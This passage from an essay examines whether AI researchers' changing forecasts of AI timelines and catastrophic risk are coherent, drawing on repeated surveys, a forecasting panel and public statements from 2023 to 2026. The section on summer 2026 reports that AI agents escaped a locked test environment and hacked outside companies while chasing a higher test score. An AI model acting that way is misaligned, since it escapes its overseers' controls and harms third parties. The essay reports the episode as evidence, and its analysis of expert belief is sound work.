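| Average probability of an extremely bad outcome | – | 14% | 9% |
| Gave an extremely bad outcome at least 10% | – | 48% | 38% |
| Wanted society to prioritise AI safety research more | 49% | 68% | 70% |

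The move from 2060 to 2047 is a modest change in credence, though it sounds large. The 2022 forecast gave machines a 10 per cent chance of doing every task by 2029 and a 50 per cent chance by 2060. A straight line between those points puts the chance by 2047 at about 33 per cent, and the 2023 forecast put it at 50 per cent. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2 would justify that change in a single person. A coherent person at 33 per cent has up to a two in three chance of reaching 50 per cent at some point, so the shift easily passes the test for large swings.

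Forecasts had not drifted steadily between 2016 and 2022 either. In *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, an early report on the 2022 survey, Grace (2022) wrote that the forecast had become about eight years shorter since 2016, going from 45 years away to 37. But six of those years had passed between the surveys, so the predicted date had moved only about two years earlier. For 15 of 18 narrower tasks that the 2016 survey had also asked about, respondents to the later survey predicted later dates than the 2016 respondents had.

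The dates themselves deserve little trust. Grace and colleagues gave some respondents years and asked for probabilities, and gave others probabilities and asked for years. In 2023 the first group put the 50 per cent point 34 years away and the second put it 17. The dates for "every task" and "every job" are 69 years apart, which is even stranger because a job is made up of tasks. The fall between the two surveys is more believable than either date, because both surveys used the same mixture of wordings.

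### Less worry, or different people?

While the date came closer, the share of respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10 per cent chance fell from 48 to 38 per cent. The same period included the most famous conversions to worry about AI. If the same 100 people had answered both times, and 5 per cent of the 52 less worried people had become worried, then 26 per cent of the 48 worried people would have had to change their minds in the other direction, about five times the rate.

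The surveys were repeated cross-sections, so they don't show how many people changed their minds. At least 2,040 of the 2023 respondents, or 73 per cent, had not answered in 2022. Turnover in the field probably isn't the main explanation for the fall in the share of respondents who gave 10 per cent or more. If the people who left the field held typical views, newcomers would have to make up a fifth of the field after only fourteen months, and none of them could have given 10 per cent or more. A difference in who chose to answer could explain the fall more easily. Grace and colleagues also added four publication venues in 2023, but respondents from those venues held similar opinions to the rest.

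About 20,000 researchers were invited to the 2023 survey, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, so roughly one in seven took part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the field's main professional association, read the questions and declined because he thought many of them assumed the perspective of people who fear extinction. If researchers like Dietterich tend to refuse, the survey overstates worry. Grace and colleagues found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, but worried people within each group may still have been more likely to answer. If that bias stayed the same from one survey to the next, it would distort estimates of how worried researchers are more than estimates of how much their worry has changed.

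A team at University College London instead asked more than 4,000 AI researchers, "What worries you most about AI?" In UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the team concluded that most were not focused on extinction. The two surveys are compatible. A researcher might give extinction a 5 per cent chance when asked for a number, and still name misinformation as the bigger worry because it seems almost certain.

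The 2023 answers are still used as a benchmark. In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compared them with the estimates of 241 language models from 33 developers. The models learned from much the same human writing, probably including reports of these surveys, so their estimates should not be counted as 241 independent opinions.

In the same month, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in another survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. In 2023, only 35 per cent of Grace and colleagues' respondents had said that slower progress would make them most optimistic. Opinion may have shifted, but the surveys asked different questions and may have attracted different kinds of respondents.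 If 35 per cent of researchers still favoured slowing down and were twice as likely as the others to respond, they would make up 52 per cent of the respondents. Someone can also favour slowing down because of a 2 per cent risk, so we can't tell from the majority how dangerous its members think AI is.

### The same people nine months later

A panel survey avoids the problem of changing respondents. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, whose members include computer scientists, economists, industry staff, policy specialists and superforecasters. In April and May 2026 it repeated for the first time a question from the summer of 2025. Panellists estimated how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale where level 7 is a "technology of the decade" such as credit cards, level 8 a "technology of the century" such as electricity, and level 9 a "technology of the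 millennium" such as agriculture.

The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74 per cent stayed within one level of their first answer, 15 per cent (about 40 people) moved up by more than that, and 11 per cent (about 29) moved down by more. If moves up and down had been equally likely, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance more than one time in five.

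The averages are more informative than the large moves. The gap between the two groups fell by about half, from 0.36 to 0.17, and both averages rose, which would not have happened if the groups had only moved toward each other's views. New AI systems are the obvious explanation, though both groups may also have been influenced by the same headlines. One shared rise is not a sign of incoherence, but a further rise each time the institute repeats the question would be harder to defend.

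The question concerns importance, not danger or speed. For speed, the panel forecast when most of its members would agree that artificial general intelligence exists, defined as a system that outperforms 90 per cent of professionals at nearly all desk work, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047, but these dates assume that it happens before 2100, which the median member of both groups thought 80 per cent likely. Multiplying the experts' medians gives a 40 per cent chance by 2050 and 60 per cent by 2065, so the date for an even chance is in the late 2050s. The 2023 survey's date was 2047, but the difference doesn't show that opinion has moved later, because the people and the definitions are both different.

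Superforecasters are also no longer the more cautious group, at least about the speed of AI progress. In the institute's 2022 tournament, they expected slower progress than the experts did. In 2026, they expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks with 80 per cent reliability by 2028, two years earlier than the experts expected. This doesn't show that any superforecaster changed their mind, because the membership of both groups differed between the two projects.

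AI progress was already overtaking some of the forecasts. When the survey opened on 20 April, the best system could complete software tasks about an hour and a half long at that reliability, and the median expert expected that length to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

### A share of votes or a probability

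One of the panel's first questions shows how a survey can misstate what people believe. The institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, and asked what percentage of panellists would say in December 2030 that each description best matched the world. The average expert answered 23 per cent for rapid progress. The institute first reported this predicted share of panellists as a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress.

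Critics pointed out that a predicted share of votes isn't a probability. One expert might be sure that the world in 2030 will be ambiguous and that 23 per cent of panellists will call it rapid. Another might think there is a 23 per cent chance of progress so fast that everyone calls it rapid, and that otherwise nobody will. Both could answer 23, though the first gives no chance to a majority vote for rapid progress. The institute accepted the criticism and changed its wording. Its question about artificial general intelligence avoids the problem by asking for the probability that more than half of panellists will agree.

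The difference matters because the panel's later forecasts of danger depend on how fast AI progresses. In May and June 2026, the panel estimated the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe in which more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers.

| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
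|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These figures suggest how much a change of mind about timing should affect someone's view of the danger. Suppose only these two scenarios were possible, and an expert with the median estimates gave rapid progress a 20 per cent chance. Their estimate of the overall risk by 2100 would be 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6 per cent. If they raised the chance of rapid progress to 40 per cent, that estimate would rise only to 5.2 per cent.

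The estimates also allow the check that Carlsmith failed when he imagined facing an advanced AI. If progress proves rapid and the same experts then put the risk at 30 per cent, they will need to justify that figure with something they learned other than the speed of progress.

### The famous converts of 2023

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks. In May 2023 Hinton left Google and told The New York Times that he had once thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, and no longer thought so. Bengio said the same year that human-level AI might be much closer than he had believed. LeCun publicly rejected their warnings about AI.

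Hinton and Bengio had good reasons to resist the idea that their life's work might be dangerous, and few people understood the technology better. The three laureates are a fairer sample than a campaigner's list because the prize committee chose them years before anyone knew who would convert. At the conversion rates in the example of the 90 opponents, two converts and one holdout favour the claim by about 3.8 to 1. But both men reacted to the same few language models within months of each other. If one would not have changed his mind without the other, the ratio falls to about 1.9 to 1.

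The claim that this supports is mainly about timing. Someone who always thought a machine smarter than people would be dangerous, but expected it after their own lifetime, can become frightened without learning anything new about the danger itself. Both have kept to the subject since, and are among the co-authors of Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

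Some researchers have become less worried, though few have become famous for it. In the institute's 2023 collaboration between sceptics and concerned participants, six of the 11 concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Group size also affects how many people switch in each direction. If 38 per cent of 1,000 researchers are worried, as in the 2023 survey, and 5 per cent of each side switches in a year, 31 people will become worried and 19 will stop. A newspaper could then list more new worriers than new optimists, even though people on both sides are equally likely to switch.

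The most vocal people may also be atypical. Tech Brew (2025) quoted the UCL team's complaint that researchers' range of views was "drowned out by the loud voices of a few powerful people".

### The doubters' year

In 2025 researchers seemed to be changing their minds in the opposite direction. Gary Marcus listed researchers who had "come around" to his doubts about language models, and presented the field as admitting that making the models larger would not be enough. Like Morano's climate list, his included only people who had moved toward his side.

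The list also failed to separate the claim that language models alone will never match human intelligence from the claim that AI progress was about to slow down. Events since then have counted against the second claim. In November 2026, the computer scientist Conitzer (2026) wrote in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that AI's abilities in programming, mathematics, research and long pieces of work had made it plausible that AI systems would design better AI systems, an idea that had always seemed futuristic.

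The first claim is harder to judge because the systems that made this progress use tools and extra training. A doubter can say they are no longer pure language models, and a supporter can reply that most of their ability still comes from a language model. If each person on the list had written down in 2025 what a language model with tools would be able to do by late 2026, observers could now check who was right.

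None of this settles whether artificial intelligence is dangerous. Conitzer argues that nobody yet has a clear framework for thinking about where AI self-improvement would lead.

### One breach and one resignation

The largest cluster of public belief changes came in the summer and autumn of 2026. On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies while trying to score higher on a security test. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive and a leading advocate of fast progress, then said it might be necessary to pace AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The same month, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support work on ways to slow the automation of AI research.

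On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and warned that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Within two days, others at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also issued warnings. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected nine of them. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that the safety researcher Paul Christiano said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

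Four days after Coxon resigned, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a global slowdown. He wrote that he had "become convinced" of the need for it over the previous few months. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed, as Isaac (2026) of The New York Times reported in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*.

These expert opinions are not independent pieces of evidence, partly because some of the same people appear several times. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed the July statement, co-wrote the paper with Hinton and Bengio, and wrote in a blog post that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at full speed for much longer. A list of expert views could count his opinion three times. Also, if ten people changed their minds because of the escape in July, an onlooker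 who has read about the escape already has most of their evidence. Their reactions add only that people who know the systems well found it alarming.

The burst in September may have come from people revealing views they already held, although it looks like a cascade. Coxon wrote that executives and senior researchers soften their language in public and express fear in private. If so, the resignation only made it safer for many of them to say what they already thought. Their statements would then be much stronger evidence than if they had followed Coxon, because each person would have formed a judgement before the others spoke, though from much of the same information. Dated private estimates from before 8 September would show which explanation is right.

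Many of these statements also don't report a change of mind about the danger. Amodei had warned of the risks for years, and he said he had changed his view of what to do about them. Signatories of the July statement ask for tools to slow development if necessary, which a person could want as a precaution. One signatory, Laura Weidinger, began her explanation with "If it's true that AI will be as transformational as electricity".

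Researchers' probability estimates don't measure the same thing. Klainerman (2026) lists several in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50 per cent without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 per cent within three years if nobody regulates or slows AI. Nobody can tell how far these three have changed their minds without knowing how they would have answered the same question a year earlier.

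One signatory, Stephanie Chan, did make a comment that bears on the drift test, writing of being "surprised again and again at how rapidly the technology advances", however often Chan updated. If someone makes eight forecasts, each as likely to be too low as too high, the chance that all eight are too low is 1 in 256. Someone who notices this pattern should raise their next forecast until it seems as likely to be too high as too low. People remember surprises better than forecasts that came true, so the real record may be less one-sided, and Chan's comment is only about the speed of progress.

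### How each side can read the record

People who think the danger is serious can point out that the converts of 2026 included those with the most to lose. Altman and Amodei run companies whose value depends on rapid progress, and they can see test results that outsiders cannot. Scepticism about their motives is still reasonable, because a slowdown that binds every company hurts a leader much less than stopping alone, and could even protect its lead. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that OpenAI decided to pause parts of its own development after the escape. That was a bigger sacrifice than agreeing with an essay, so it is better evidence that the company was alarmed.

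Sceptics reasonably reply that people who expect AI to change everything are more likely to seek jobs at such companies, while people who think it overrated are more likely to study something else. The views of a thousand worried employees may therefore reflect who applied as much as what they saw. But if this kind of selection were strong, forecasts should differ by profession, and in the panel's first three rounds computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave much the same answers about progress. Selection could still operate within each profession, since the institute invited the panellists and they chose to join.

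Sceptics can also cite the surveys of AI authors, in which the median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5 per cent in 2016, 2022 and 2023, even as the expected date of human-level AI came closer. This is good evidence that the field as a whole did not follow Hinton and Bengio in 2023, but the surveys were too early to show how it responded to agents that escaped a test in 2026.

The panel is well placed to find out. In May and June 2026, just before the escape and Coxon's resignation, its members estimated the chance of catastrophe, and most of them don't work for the companies involved. They put it at 10 per cent in a world of rapid progress. If the institute asks them the same questions again, a rise in that figure would mean that these events had changed their view of the danger. If only their forecasts of speed rise, they will have changed their minds about the date.
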